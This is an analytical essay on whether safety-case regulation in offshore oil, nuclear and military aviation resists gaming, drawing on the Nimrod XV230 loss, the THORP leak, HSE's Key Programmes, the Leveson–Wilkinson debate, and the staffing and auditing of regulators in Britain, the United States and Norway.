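Accident records do not show that safety cases work better. *Regulatory approaches* (2017), an article in the *Journal of Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, compares major incidents, spills and deaths in the American, British, Norwegian and Australian oil and gas industries and finds no regime clearly better, though the data are incomplete. The argument that safety cases resist gaming is therefore theoretical. It has four premises, and each depends on an assumption about the person who reads the case.

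In a safety case, the operator carries the burden of proof. An inspector enforcing a rule has to prove a violation, whereas a safety case assessor can refuse a case because the operator has not justified acceptance. A vague or incomplete file should therefore count against the operator, which bears the same burden in court after an accident. But this depends on the assessor treating doubt as grounds for refusal, even when an expensive platform is waiting to start. HSE's guidance partly departs from that approach, because one of its criteria for acceptance is that there be no *prima facie* (apparent at first sight) evidence of serious non-compliance. An assessor who knows little will see less of that evidence.

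The operator also has no list to complete. Under a duty to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), it always has to answer what else it could do, whereas a carmaker is finished once it passes the emissions test. The American offshore management-system rules set no goal like ALARP, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2016 that a culture of minimal compliance seemed to persist in the Gulf of Mexico. This is consistent with the idea that an open-ended duty discourages minimal compliance, although the American regime also differed in other ways.

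For this to work, the reader has to know what else is possible, such as what other operators have installed and roughly what it cost. Otherwise the reader can consider only the options the operator listed. The guidance also reintroduces checklists. HSE's 2006 document sets out 36 principles, and a consultant could write a file that addresses every one without learning much about the rig.

A third reason for optimism is that people can challenge explicit claims. A critic can test the claim that dampers will close within 10 seconds, and a prosecutor can quote it if the operator knew it was false. HSE regards an intentionally misleading case as a serious offence because it accepts cases based on what they contain. An operator that wants to hide a weakness must either leave it out or make a false statement that somebody might check.

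This assumes that the reader has time to look for defeaters and can get at the evidence behind the claims. Wilkinson reports that some older nuclear plants had safety cases made up of thousands of documents. Early offshore cases were also too bulky to be much use to the crews, partly because inspectors had asked for more detail so that they could judge and enforce the case. Making a case more explicit can therefore defeat its purpose, because a false claim is harder to find in a longer document. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson raises the deeper objection that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice only the evidence that it is.

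The last premise is that the operator must search for its own hazards. An operator knows its installation better than any official does, and the search can lead to safety improvements before the regulator reads the case. While preparing its case, the operator of one platform from the 1970s noticed long stretches of pressure-relief pipe with no emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on changes. Another operator decided to move its living quarters to a separate structure 70 metres from the rest of the complex.

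These examples come from Wilkinson, an advocate of safety cases who was describing an industry that had just lost 167 men. They show that an operator that wants to find hazards can do so. An operator that would rather not find them can hold the same meetings and fill in the same worksheets. Its assessor then has to notice what is missing from the documents, which is harder than finding a flaw in what they contain.

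Suppose, as a simple model, that an installation has one serious hidden hazard. An honest operator has a 50 percent chance of finding it and always fixes what it finds. If the operator misses the hazard, an ordinary assessor has a 20 percent chance of noticing the gap. Overall, the hazard remains when the safety case is accepted 40 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.8), or 15 percent of the time with an expert assessor who notices 70 percent of such gaps. If the operator deliberately leaves the hazard out of the safety case, the assessor is the only safeguard, and the figures double to 80 and 30 percent.

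## Accepted safety cases that missed high risk

Somebody other than the operator has to read a safety case closely enough to notice any gaps the operator left. For the Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, the independent adviser signed off the manufacturer's reports without reading any of them. The reports listed the fire hazard that later destroyed one of the aircraft, but nobody had properly assessed it.

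### Nimrod: fuel beside a hot pipe

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire after refuelling in the air over Afghanistan, then exploded. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

He blamed three design changes made over about 20 years. In about 1969 the manufacturer fitted a duct that carried hot air from the engines through a compartment beside a fuel tank. Its successor connected an extra air-conditioning unit to the duct in about 1979 and installed permanent equipment for in-flight refuelling in about 1989. On XV230 a tank probably overflowed through a relief valve during refuelling. The fuel could then run back along the outside of the aircraft, seep in through joints and touch the duct, which could reach 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the compartment, which had no automatic extinguisher.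 *MASSC Issue 3*, a UK Ministry of Defence manual on safety cases, points out that quite possibly nothing had broken, since the valve and the duct both worked as designed.

Military regulations had required safety cases since September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case lasted from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, successor to the original manufacturers, wrote most of it, and the ministry's Nimrod project team completed it. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The manual lists several errors in the finished document.

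| According to the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The compartment had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines were starting | It was routinely in use throughout the flight, for air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition |
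| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

If the figure for leaks applied to a whole aircraft, a fleet flying 10,000 hours a year would have had one leak in a century. Mechanics and aircrew could probably have corrected all four errors. But Haddon-Cave (2017) said in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that nobody at the Nimrod's base took part in the work and few people there knew that the safety case existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, gave full access to the document.

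### How three organisations approved it

BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire started by the duct, was both. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE gave the misleading impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.

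The ministry's project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. According to Haddon-Cave, it signed off the work during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The team later dealt with the remaining hazards itself and classed one of them, H73, as "tolerable". QinetiQ never clarified its role. It sent a poorly briefed employee to the critical meeting and asked no intelligent questions there.

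Three organisations nominally had a chance to catch the hazard. If each had independently had a 50 percent chance of doing so, all three would have missed it only one time in eight. But when two reviewers approve a report without reading it, the hazard is no more likely to be caught than if the writer had worked alone.

All three organisations assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. This was weak evidence even for a clean record, because the permanent refuelling equipment was only about 15 years old. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

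The project team was also under pressure to save money. The review's thirteenth chapter, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes a target of cutting military logistics costs by 20 percent in about five years. The team's leaders gave the safety case less attention than it needed, partly because they were busy meeting such targets.

Most of this was neglect, but hiding the unfinished work from the customer comes close to gaming. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. This is plausible, because BAE had already identified hazard H73 while preparing the case. Nobody then made BAE finish assessing it.

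### Haddon-Cave's twelve faults

Haddon-Cave listed twelve faults he considered common in military safety cases. Many were too long, used obscure language, and cost far more than the risks justified. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. For old aircraft, the writers often gathered decades-old design documents and ignored wear and ageing.

He blamed much of this on who wrote the documents and why. The ministry routinely hired consultants, some of whom had never seen the aircraft, and left out the people who flew and repaired it. The consultants wrote to satisfy a regulation and tried to show that the aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. Auditors checked the process but not the content, and the finished document went unused.

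These faults also occurred outside the armed forces. Haddon-Cave cites a former railway inspector's evidence to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. The inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. ONR, the nuclear regulator, now includes the Nimrod faults in an appendix to its guidance for inspectors.

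### THORP: a leak that staff should have noticed

The Nimrod's safety case described equipment that the aircraft did not have. A safety case can also fail because it describes checks that people do not carry out. THORP, a plant at Sellafield in north-west England, dissolved used nuclear fuel in acid to recover uranium and plutonium. In April 2005 a camera inspection found that a pipe had broken and about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel had collected on the floor of a sealed cell. It contained about 20 tonnes of uranium and 160 kilograms of plutonium, and had probably been leaking for months.

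The plant's safety case allowed for the possibility of a leak. The cell had a steel lining to hold any leaked liquid, and staff were supposed to detect a leak early by sampling the sump, a pit in the floor, and monitoring the liquid level there. But they did not take all the samples, did not act on signs of a leak, and had become used to unreliable instruments. HSE's investigators described a culture in which ignoring alarms and some key operating instructions had become normal. The operator pleaded guilty to breaking its licence conditions, and in 2006 a court fined it £500,000.

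THORP's safety case partly succeeded, because the lining held and nobody was hurt. The lining worked without needing daily attention. A prescriptive rule could have required the same samples, and staff could have neglected them in the same way. Under either approach, an inspector could have found the problem by comparing the sampling schedule with the laboratory's records.

### Key Programme 3: 100 platforms with accepted cases

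HSE looked for similar neglect across the North Sea from 2004 to 2007 in an inspection campaign called Key Programme 3, which examined how operators maintained the equipment that prevents or limits major accidents. According to Drilling Contractor's *3 year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity*, low oil prices in the 1990s had led companies to cut staff and maintenance, many installations had reached the end of their intended lives, and two people died in 2002 because equipment or structures failed.

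Inspectors visited 40 percent of about 250 installations, according to Offshore Technology. Every installation needed an accepted safety case to operate. The inspectors usually worked in teams of three, including two specialists, and followed standard templates. They recorded tests of individual items, such as emergency shutdown valves and ventilation dampers, according to HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*. For each topic, an installation received a red light for a major failing, amber for an isolated failure or an incomplete system, and green if it complied.

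Nearly 60 percent of the installations did not meet the desired standard for the physical state of the plant. Some were good, and HSE was struck by how much installations varied, even within the same company. SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) reported that inspectors also found backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance, about a year's work for 13 people. Powell's *Drilling Contractor* article on the results reported that the industry poorly understood how the decay of ordinary equipment could affect the control of a major accident.

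HSE chose these installations for reasons other than past disasters, so its results avoid the main weakness of accident inquiries. If it had picked 100 at random, a result close to 60 percent would imply that roughly half to two thirds of all British installations fell short.

The results show that an accepted safety case was poor evidence that the operator was maintaining its plant. A claim that dampers will close in ten seconds can be true when HSE accepts the case and false after five years of salt and missed maintenance. The 60 percent figure is not the false-pass rate of British safety cases, because many of the cases may have been accurate when HSE accepted them, and a platform can be in poor physical condition without being likely to explode. Nobody inspected American platforms of the same age in the same way, and they might have done just as badly.

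HSE discovered this by sending specialists to check. A 2009 follow-up found that the industry had made good progress but needed to do more to maintain it.

### Leveson's objections and Wilkinson's replies

Leveson, who teaches at MIT, advised the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster at a time when many people were suggesting that the United States adopt safety cases. She read everything she could find about them and argued against the idea in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Peter Wilkinson answered her in a review of the paper, which he revised in 2014. He had worked on Britain's offshore regime at HSE and was later the main architect of Australia's offshore regulator, so he was partly defending his own work.

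Leveson's main objection is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes or has been asked to show. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, Leveson (2014) wrote that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect. She thinks reviewers have this bias too, because they start from the operator's argument. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write a safety case without this bias.

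Wilkinson agrees that the bias is important, but says this is why British and Australian regulators challenge safety cases so rigorously, and that Leveson pays too little attention to their role. His reply depends on whether regulators do this in practice. HSE told inspectors in its guidance to rely on judgement instead of extensive scrutiny, which suggests that they challenge safety cases less rigorously than he describes. He also doesn't directly answer Leveson's point that regulators may share the bias.

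Other engineers on the mailing list doubted that prescriptive regulation avoids confirmation bias. Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who approve airliner designs for the American authorities would not suffer badly from it too. The 737 MAX suggests that they sometimes do. Another contributor described a hazard analysis for a road tunnel, required by an industry standard, in which a confident consultant began by presenting a ready-made list of standard hazards. Confirmation bias can therefore affect any regulation that requires people to judge what might go wrong. A rule about the length of a cement plug is largely immune because it doesn't require that judgment.

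In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson also objects that engineers often begin their safety work too late and concentrate on compliance. Once the design is final, a serious flaw is expensive to fix, and the writer of the safety case is tempted to explain it away. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, calls the result an "apologetic safety case", in which the writer finds a reason to accept something that does not quite work as intended.

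Wilkinson does not answer this objection separately, but says that experienced practitioners already know about most of the problems she raises and that mature regimes have largely dealt with them. Habli and colleagues reject the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, although they consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism. A late safety case can still be useful, as on some old North Sea platforms, but the objection remains serious whenever the operator cannot afford to act on the safety case's findings.

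The sharpest dispute is over accident rates. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support her claim. The figures he pointed to begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, so they cannot show whether safety cases reduced accidents.

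It is also unclear what Leveson was comparing offshore oil with. Drilling is more dangerous than many other industries under any form of regulation. In the mailing-list discussion, she pointed out that civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme have excellent records without safety cases. Wilkinson answered that one organisation runs the submarines, which come in only a few classes, whereas oil companies operate many different installations, often with unique designs. Leveson also warned on the list that it is "dicey at best" to connect national accident rates with forms of regulation, and by that standard her claim about offshore accidents is no evidence against safety cases.

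Wilkinson also thinks she relies too heavily on the Nimrod, which he considers a seriously flawed model of a safety case regime. He has a point, because the Ministry of Defence commissioned and approved the case and also operated the aircraft, and no outside regulator could refuse permission to fly. But the complaints at Ladbroke Grove came from an industry that had an outside regulator, so having one does not by itself prevent the same faults.

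Leveson and Wilkinson also disagree about firms' motives. Leveson reported in 2014 that some American companies promoting safety cases hoped to escape strict procedural standards, write whatever they liked and save money. Wilkinson replied to a similar suggestion in her paper that safety cases were neither cheap nor easy for British operators, and that Britain adopted them because of Lord Cullen's findings. Both could be right, since a company might reasonably expect an American safety case to be cheaper if it doubts that the regulator would have enough specialists to challenge it.

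### What research has found

Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review, written by the consultancy Vectra for HSE, that found good support for the view that safety cases improve the identification and control of hazards. Some organisations had never before examined their operations so systematically. Views on whether safety cases improve safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. Better hazard identification is encouraging, but it does not necessarily mean fewer disasters, and people who have spent months on a document may overrate its value.

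*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports interviews with nine practitioners and experts and has the same limitation. They generally found safety cases useful for explaining safety arguments and managing problems across specialities, but complained about poor software tools, difficulty fitting the work into development, and a shortage of experienced people. Nine people cannot represent the whole profession, and none of them could say how many dangerous systems had been accepted.

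Some researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves by assigning a number to each piece of evidence and combining these into one number for the main claim. Graydon and Holloway examined a range of these methods for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). The methods' inventors had usually supported them with an example that gave a plausible answer, rather than with an experiment or a comparison with past cases. Graydon and Holloway found that the methods could also give implausible answers, and recommended more validation before anybody relies on them to approve a critical system.

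An invented example shows how such a number could encourage gaming. Suppose an installation is safe only if ten independent claims are all true, and each has a 95 percent chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

The omission an assessor most needs to notice is a missing hazard. If the operator leaves one out here, only nine claims remain and the figure rises to 63 percent, although the installation is no safer.

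Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) limit this danger by calculating probabilities only for cases whose logic they have already judged sound. They see the numbers as useful mainly for less critical systems, where engineers must decide how much effort is worthwhile. This restriction is sensible, but it still relies on someone noticing that the argument has left something out.

### Risk cases

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" to remind people that their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. Each type of aircraft would have one concise risk case, backed by a single risk register. The armed services and their regulator would write it themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He wanted risk cases to be SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate,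 easy to understand and document-lite.

Involving the mechanics is the most valuable of these changes, because they knew how often fuel leaked. A shorter document would also have made it harder to hide that 40 percent of the hazards were open. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid advised writers to argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe, and to point out where more work is needed. Haddon-Cave endorsed this approach, which lets a writer admit an unsolved problem without undermining the whole document.

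Bringing the work in-house is less certain to help. The project team that classed H73 as tolerable was part of the ministry and faced its budget cuts. A regulator that helps write a risk case may also find it harder to judge the result impartially. Renaming the document won't change much if its author still expects to lose a contract or a promotion for reporting bad news.

The ministry's manual still uses the term "safety case", but it adopts some of the proposal's substance by requiring operators and maintainers to take part. It also provides no template, to keep people from filling one in without thinking.

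### Arguing that the system is unsafe

A more direct remedy for confirmation bias is to have somebody argue the opposite. The engineers trying to show that the Nimrod was safe looked no further after counting on a fire extinguisher that did not exist. An engineer asked to show that the aircraft could catch fire would probably have looked first for places where fuel could meet hot metal. That search would have led to the duct, and then to questions about how often the fuel system leaked and what would put out a fire.

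The arrangement works only if the critic is free to show that the safety case is wrong. An operator that chooses and pays its own critic can ask for weak objections that it already knows how to answer. The regulator could instead appoint the critic and charge the operator for the work. The critic would also need access to the installation and the people who run it, because documents can be wrong, as the Nimrod's were about the aircraft. Some objections will be wrong, so the operator will sometimes spend money investigating dangers that do not exist.

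Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, build this kind of criticism into the safety case. They judge confidence by the soundness of the logic, the probabilities, the results of a deliberate search for objections (called defeaters), and the risks that remain. Engineers record each defeater and either resolve it or justify accepting the remaining risk. A later reader can then see which doubts the engineers considered and judge how well they answered them.

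But recording a doubt does not resolve it. BAE's open hazards were, in effect, a long list of recorded doubts, and the ministry approved the work anyway. A stricter rule would prevent acceptance while any defeater that could lead to a major accident remained open, unless a named senior person accepted the risk in writing. An operator could still game that rule by closing defeaters on weak grounds, as the ministry's team did when it classed H73 as tolerable. So the regulator itself would need to check the evidence for some of the closed defeaters, if possible on the installation.

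Researchers could test these remedies without waiting for accidents. A contributor to the same mailing-list discussion proposed experiments to test which kinds of errors reviewers are good at finding and whether an explicit safety argument helps or hinders them. Suppose experienced assessors receive a file containing one planted flaw, like the false claim about the Nimrod's extinguisher, and half of them must first write an argument that the system is unsafe. If this raised the share who found the flaw from 20 to 40 percent, an experiment with about 80 assessors in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Finding 160 qualified people might be the hardest part, but planting several flaws in each file would reduce the number needed.

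## What each form demands of the regulator

A safety case is hard to game only if qualified assessors have time to question it. Around 2015, the offshore division of Britain's safety regulator, HSE, employed about 125 people to oversee some 320 installations, according to the Transportation Research Board. An experiment with 160 qualified assessors would need more people than the division had. Prescriptive rules and outcome metrics also need experts, but at different times and usually in smaller numbers.

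| | Prescriptive rule | Outcome metric | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the regulator needs experts** | When it writes or updates the rule, and when an operator asks for an exemption | When it chooses the measure, and when it audits the data | For every new case, major revision and inspection |
| **What kind** | Engineers who know the technology; inspectors mainly need to know the rule | Statisticians, and people who know the work well enough to recognise a false record | Specialists in each major hazard who can hold their own against the operator's engineers |
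| **How much per operator** | Little, because one rule covers the whole industry | Little if instruments do the counting, more if operators do | A great deal, because installations differ |
| **What happens without them** | Rules go out of date, and officials grant exemptions they don't understand | Operators report false figures, or the regulator counts whatever is easiest to count | Acceptance becomes a formality |

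### How far a regulator can spread its experts

Prescriptive rules let a regulator use its best engineers once, to write the rules. The US offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), takes many of its rules from industry standards, so it needs specialists who can argue on the committees that write those standards. Its inspectors work from a standard list. They look from the helicopter for leaked oil, walk around the platform, test safety devices with the crew and read the paperwork. An inspection usually takes a few hours. In 2016, about 120 inspectors covered more than 2,100 facilities and issued nearly 2,400 notices of violations.

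Granting an exemption from a prescriptive rule can require more expertise than applying the rule. The official who approved the depth of BP's plug at Macondo could have applied the ordinary limit by reading one number off a diagram, but he needed to understand lockdown sleeves to judge the exception.

Outcome metrics demand even less of the regulator when the outcome is an airliner crash, but they demand more when operators supply the figures. The Transportation Research Board reports that in many areas of policy, people judged on data they collect themselves have massaged or invented it. It suggests that regulators also watch measures outside the legal standard, where manipulation may show up, but this requires someone who knows which measures to watch. At Dallas-Fort Worth, investigators needed experienced controllers and hundreds of hours of recordings to correct one centre's figures.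 Offshore platforms are so remote and scattered that tracking their leaks may be harder than checking that they have the right equipment.

A regulator short of experts may also pick the wrong thing to measure. The Board compares this to a drunk looking for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there.

Safety cases demand the most labour from the regulator. HSE reviews about 100 a year, using specialists in subjects from well engineering to diving. An inspection can take a team two or three days. In 2015, HSE carried out 135 planned inspections at 104 installations. In these and 92 investigations, it found more than 750 failures to comply, but it issued only 35 enforcement notices and settled the rest in other ways. The number of notices doesn't show whether HSE was too lenient or got the problems fixed without them.

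| | United States | Britain | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore installations | More than 2,000 | About 320 | About 140 |
| Staff | About 120 inspectors | About 125 in the offshore division | About 170 in the whole agency |
| Installations per member of staff | About 17 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

These figures, from around 2015 and 2016, exaggerate the contrast. The American count leaves out BSEE's engineers, who numbered 129 in 2015. Including them would lower the ratio to about eight installations per person. The Norwegian agency also supervises some plants on land, and many Gulf of Mexico platforms are much smaller and simpler than those in the North Sea.

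Still, the likely number of reviews is discouraging for anyone who wants to copy the British system. At the British rate, 2,000 American installations would produce about 625 safety case reviews a year. The number of structures has since fallen to nearly 1,300, according to the Department of the Interior's July 2026 order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, but that would still mean about 400 reviews a year. Cases for small platforms would be shorter and more alike, so the work might not grow in proportion to the number of reviews. The Transportation Research Board nevertheless thought it impractical for American regulators to work as the North Sea ones do.

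### Pay, training and rotation

Regulators have to recruit these specialists from the industry they regulate, or at least compete with it for them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that in 2012 HSE paid most of its mid-level offshore specialists between £67,213 and £77,499 (about $109,000 to $126,000), while their onshore counterparts earned between £37,303 and £46,937. Specialists in Aberdeen, the centre of the British oil industry, also received a £10,000 allowance. BSEE paid its mid-level petroleum engineers about $62,000 to $84,000.

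The American regulator was badly understaffed before the Macondo blowout, with about 55 inspectors for 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. The number of staff working on permits and inspections had fallen by 36 percent since 1983, although offshore oil production had nearly tripled between 1982 and 2007.

By April 2015, BSEE had 92 inspectors in the Gulf. Engineers were harder to find. In March 2012 BSEE's director told Congress that inspector hiring had risen 50 percent since the blowout but engineer hiring only 10 percent. New petroleum engineers could earn about $80,000 in industry, while BSEE's entry-level salaries started at about $36,000. In 2014 the agency hired 88 people but grew by the equivalent of nine full-time employees, so it was mostly replacing people who had left.

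This shortage affects some forms of regulation more than others. An agency that can hire inspectors but not engineers can still enforce a rule about the length of a plug, but it will struggle to judge whether an operator has found all its major hazards.

Even a well-funded regulator needs time to build expertise. HSE's recruits from industry spend their first two years in training, where they take courses and work alongside experienced inspectors, and they can lose their jobs if they fail the assessments. The manual for assessing safety cases is more than 300 pages long. New inspectors at the NRC also need about two years of courses and assessments, some in simulated reactor control rooms. An inspector who leaves for industry after five years has therefore spent about two of them learning the job.

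HSE tries to move the inspectors who deal directly with companies to a different company every two to three years, before they become too comfortable. This makes it harder for an operator to cultivate a friendly inspector, but each new inspector has to learn the installations from scratch. The NRC relies more on familiarity and keeps at least two inspectors permanently at each nuclear power plant.

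Since 1999 HSE has aimed to recover its offshore costs from British operators, and in April 2016 it charged them £266 for each hour of an inspector's time. At that rate, a 200-hour review would cost an operator £53,200, which is little compared with the cost of a platform. The NRC had to raise at least 90 percent of its budget from fees, but BSEE got most of its money from Congress, which can cut the budget when memories of a disaster fade.

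Consultants who studied the British change saw no sign that fees had made HSE more lenient, which is an obvious worry when firms fund their regulator. Enforcement notices and prosecutions increased after charging began, and the share of safety cases that HSE accepted stayed about the same. The consultants could not tell whether safety had improved.

### SEMS: a plan that no official has to accept

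The American rule on safety and environmental management systems (SEMS) avoids much of this expense because offshore operators don't need BSEE to accept their programme before they start work.

James Watson, then BSEE's director, said in 2012 that this was deliberate, because the agency did not want companies to rely on the government to manage safety for them. This is a serious argument, and Norway's regulator also declines to formally accept management systems, partly so that nobody thinks the state has taken over the duty to ensure safety.

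Lack of expertise also played a part. In 2009, BSEE's predecessor, MMS, reported that most commenters on its plans wanted a third party to approve the programmes, because MMS might lack the resources and expertise to approve even one for each operator. The Gulf had 133 operators in 2014, so one programme each would have been only slightly more documents than HSE reviews in a year.

At first, operators could audit their own programmes. BSEE found that they seemed more interested in documenting a programme than in using it, and that they tended to adopt standard programmes instead of designing one for their own operations. After the first round of audits ended in 2013, it complained that some reports were "nothing more than a completed checklist". Some people in the industry call this "pencil-whipping". The rule led some companies to set up a formal safety management system for the first time,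 but BSEE had little means of telling whether a well-documented system worked in practice.

A regulator's own reviews can turn into checklists for the same reason. The US pipeline regulator depends on state inspectors to check the safety programmes of local gas distributors. It gives them an 11-page form with about 50 questions, most of which need only a yes or no. One is whether the operator has "demonstrated an understanding of its system". For long-distance gas pipelines, the agency's own auditors use a 132-page manual with instructions to examine records and interview staff.

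The shorter form partly reflects simpler requirements, but the Transportation Research Board thinks the agency also recognised that not every state could carry out a detailed audit. A yes-or-no question about an operator's understanding is useful only if the inspector understands the system too.

Some firms avoid even this level of scrutiny. The Board cites a study of American risk-management plans for hazardous chemicals, which found that some smaller firms moved chemicals off-site to stay below the regulatory threshold. Some of the chemicals ended up in unsafe storage, which increased the risk. A regulator needs little knowledge of chemistry to notice this, but it does need to ask where the chemicals went.

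### Borrowing experts from the industry

A regulator without enough experts can delegate work to the firm's own, as the FAA does at Boeing. The firm pays these experts, and they know the design better than most officials could, but the firm can also pressure them or leave the regulator poorly informed, as with the 737 MAX. Delegation saves the regulator routine work, but the regulator still needs engineers who know enough to take back the most important decisions.

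Outside auditors are further removed from the firm. Since 2013 the SEMS rule has required operators to hire accredited auditors, who must examine each programme within two years of its start and every three years after that. BSEE lacks the ability to accredit the auditors itself, so it leaves this to the Center for Offshore Safety, which is sponsored by the same industry that pays the auditors.

The simplest way to game this system is to choose an undemanding auditor. The auditing company DNV GL reported in 2015 that some competitors were auditing facilities that were not operating, which it refused to do. When no one is working, an auditor can learn little beyond what the documents contain. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also pointed out that the law did not require auditors to act independently or consistently.

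BSEE has some protection against this. It sees the audit plan 30 days in advance, can change the list of facilities, and sends staff to some audits, though the rule doesn't require it to. It could also repeat a random tenth of the audits itself. An auditor who did 20 audits would then have an 88 percent chance of having at least one repeated. Repeating audits would also give BSEE's staff practice that they lose if they only read other people's reports.

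Britain's independent verifiers have the narrower job of checking equipment, such as valves and fire pumps, instead of the management system. The operator also pays for this work, and can define it narrowly or find reasons to dismiss the verifier's reservations. A verifier may also fail to look, as the Nimrod's independent adviser did. But a claim that a valve closes in ten seconds is easier to recheck than a claim that managers take safety seriously, so verification is the better substitute where hazards are known. It will not reveal a hazard that nobody has listed.

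HSE can use third-party audits to supplement its own work because it has specialists who can read an outsider's report critically. Regulators without such specialists need outside experts more, but can rely on them less because they are less able to spot flaws in the reports.

### Elected safety representatives

Workers know things that auditors and officials are unlikely to discover in a short visit, such as which alarm the crew ignores. After Piper Alpha, Britain gave everyone working on an offshore installation, including contractors, the right to elect safety representatives. These representatives can inspect equipment, investigate accidents and complaints, and report dangers to the regulator if managers do not act. The operator must consult them about the safety case but doesn't have to accept their proposals. Their employers pay them for the time they spend on this work.

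The SEMS rule offers much less. It requires operators to consult their employees, but managers decide which employees are "appropriate" and how much they take part. Operators do not have to consult contractors, who made up 118 of the 126 people on the Deepwater Horizon. An operator can satisfy the rule by consulting a few of its own employees on land while contractors do the dangerous work.

In 2012 an explosion killed several workers on a Gulf platform owned by Black Elk Energy. All 24 people on board worked for contractors, so none of them had a right under the rule to take part in managing safety there. BSEE's investigators found that fear of losing their jobs had kept contractors from stopping the unsafe work.

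American workers also have a duty to stop work that presents an imminent danger. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board warned that this duty lets a company blame workers after an accident for not stopping the work. British law gives safety representatives powers but no duty to use them, and Norwegian representatives can halt work without being liable for the cost.

Representatives cannot replace specialists, however. Supervisors on the Deepwater Horizon doubted that crew members recognised all the major hazards, and one said that "they don't know what they don't know". Workers are best placed to say whether a safety case describes their platform accurately, but they may be less able to check its calculation of blast pressure.

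### Key Programme 1: what published leak data can reveal

Published data let unions, rival companies and journalists do some of the regulator's monitoring. Between 2000 and 2004, HSE worked with industry and unions on Key Programme 1, a campaign to halve the number of reportable offshore oil and gas leaks. They classed each gas leak as minor, significant or major by its size, rate and duration. Operators measured and reported the leaks, and HSE analysed the results.

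HSE's report on the first year recorded a 33 percent fall in major leaks and a 50 percent rise in reports of minor ones. HSE attributed the rise to greater awareness that operators had to report small leaks. If so, reporting had improved, but a regulator that looked only at the total could easily have thought that safety was getting worse.

In an invented example, major leaks fall from 12 to 8 and minor ones rise from 100 to 150, so the total rises by 41 percent. An operator that wanted to look safer could produce part of this pattern by recording major leaks as minor. But reclassifying four leaks would explain only four of the 50 extra minor ones, so better reporting would still be the more likely reason for most of the increase. The fall from 12 to 8 could also be due to chance. To rule out reclassification, an engineer would have to check how operators had estimated the size of their largest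 "minor" leaks.

The American data were too sparse for this kind of analysis. Operators had to report a gas leak only if it shut down equipment or a process, and in six years they never reported more than 17 a year. In 2003 the industry had opposed a proposal to make it report any leak that could have reached an explosive concentration, arguing that this would be burdensome.

In Britain, HSE publishes enforcement notices and figures on how often platforms leak, but it keeps safety cases confidential. It used to release summaries, and stopped for security reasons after the attacks of September 2001. Outside experts therefore cannot examine the arguments that convinced HSE the platforms were safe enough.

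### Norway: experts who gave consent too early

Norway should have had the least trouble, judging by staff numbers, because its Petroleum Safety Authority (since renamed the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority) had more employees than there were offshore installations. The agency stationed teams of specialists at operators' onshore control rooms, where they met company staff regularly and could see whether operators were keeping their promises. It preferred the word "supervision" to "inspection", and gave "consent" instead of approval.

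In January 2019 the country's Auditor General, Riksrevisjonen, published a critical report on the agency. *Investigation of the PSA's follow-up of health, safety and environment* found that the agency generally followed up incidents and reports of concern well, but that in the cases examined, its supervision had little effect on how companies dealt with safety problems. It also found that the agency had allowed the Goliat oil platform to start up before anyone had properly ensured that it was safe.

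The Italian company Eni installed Goliat in the Barents Sea in 2015 and began production in March 2016. The Barents Observer (2019) reported 57 safety incidents, 34 of them after production began. Ten were gas leaks, and production stopped as many as seven times. Conscientious reporting can partly explain a high count, but it does not easily explain repeated shutdowns.

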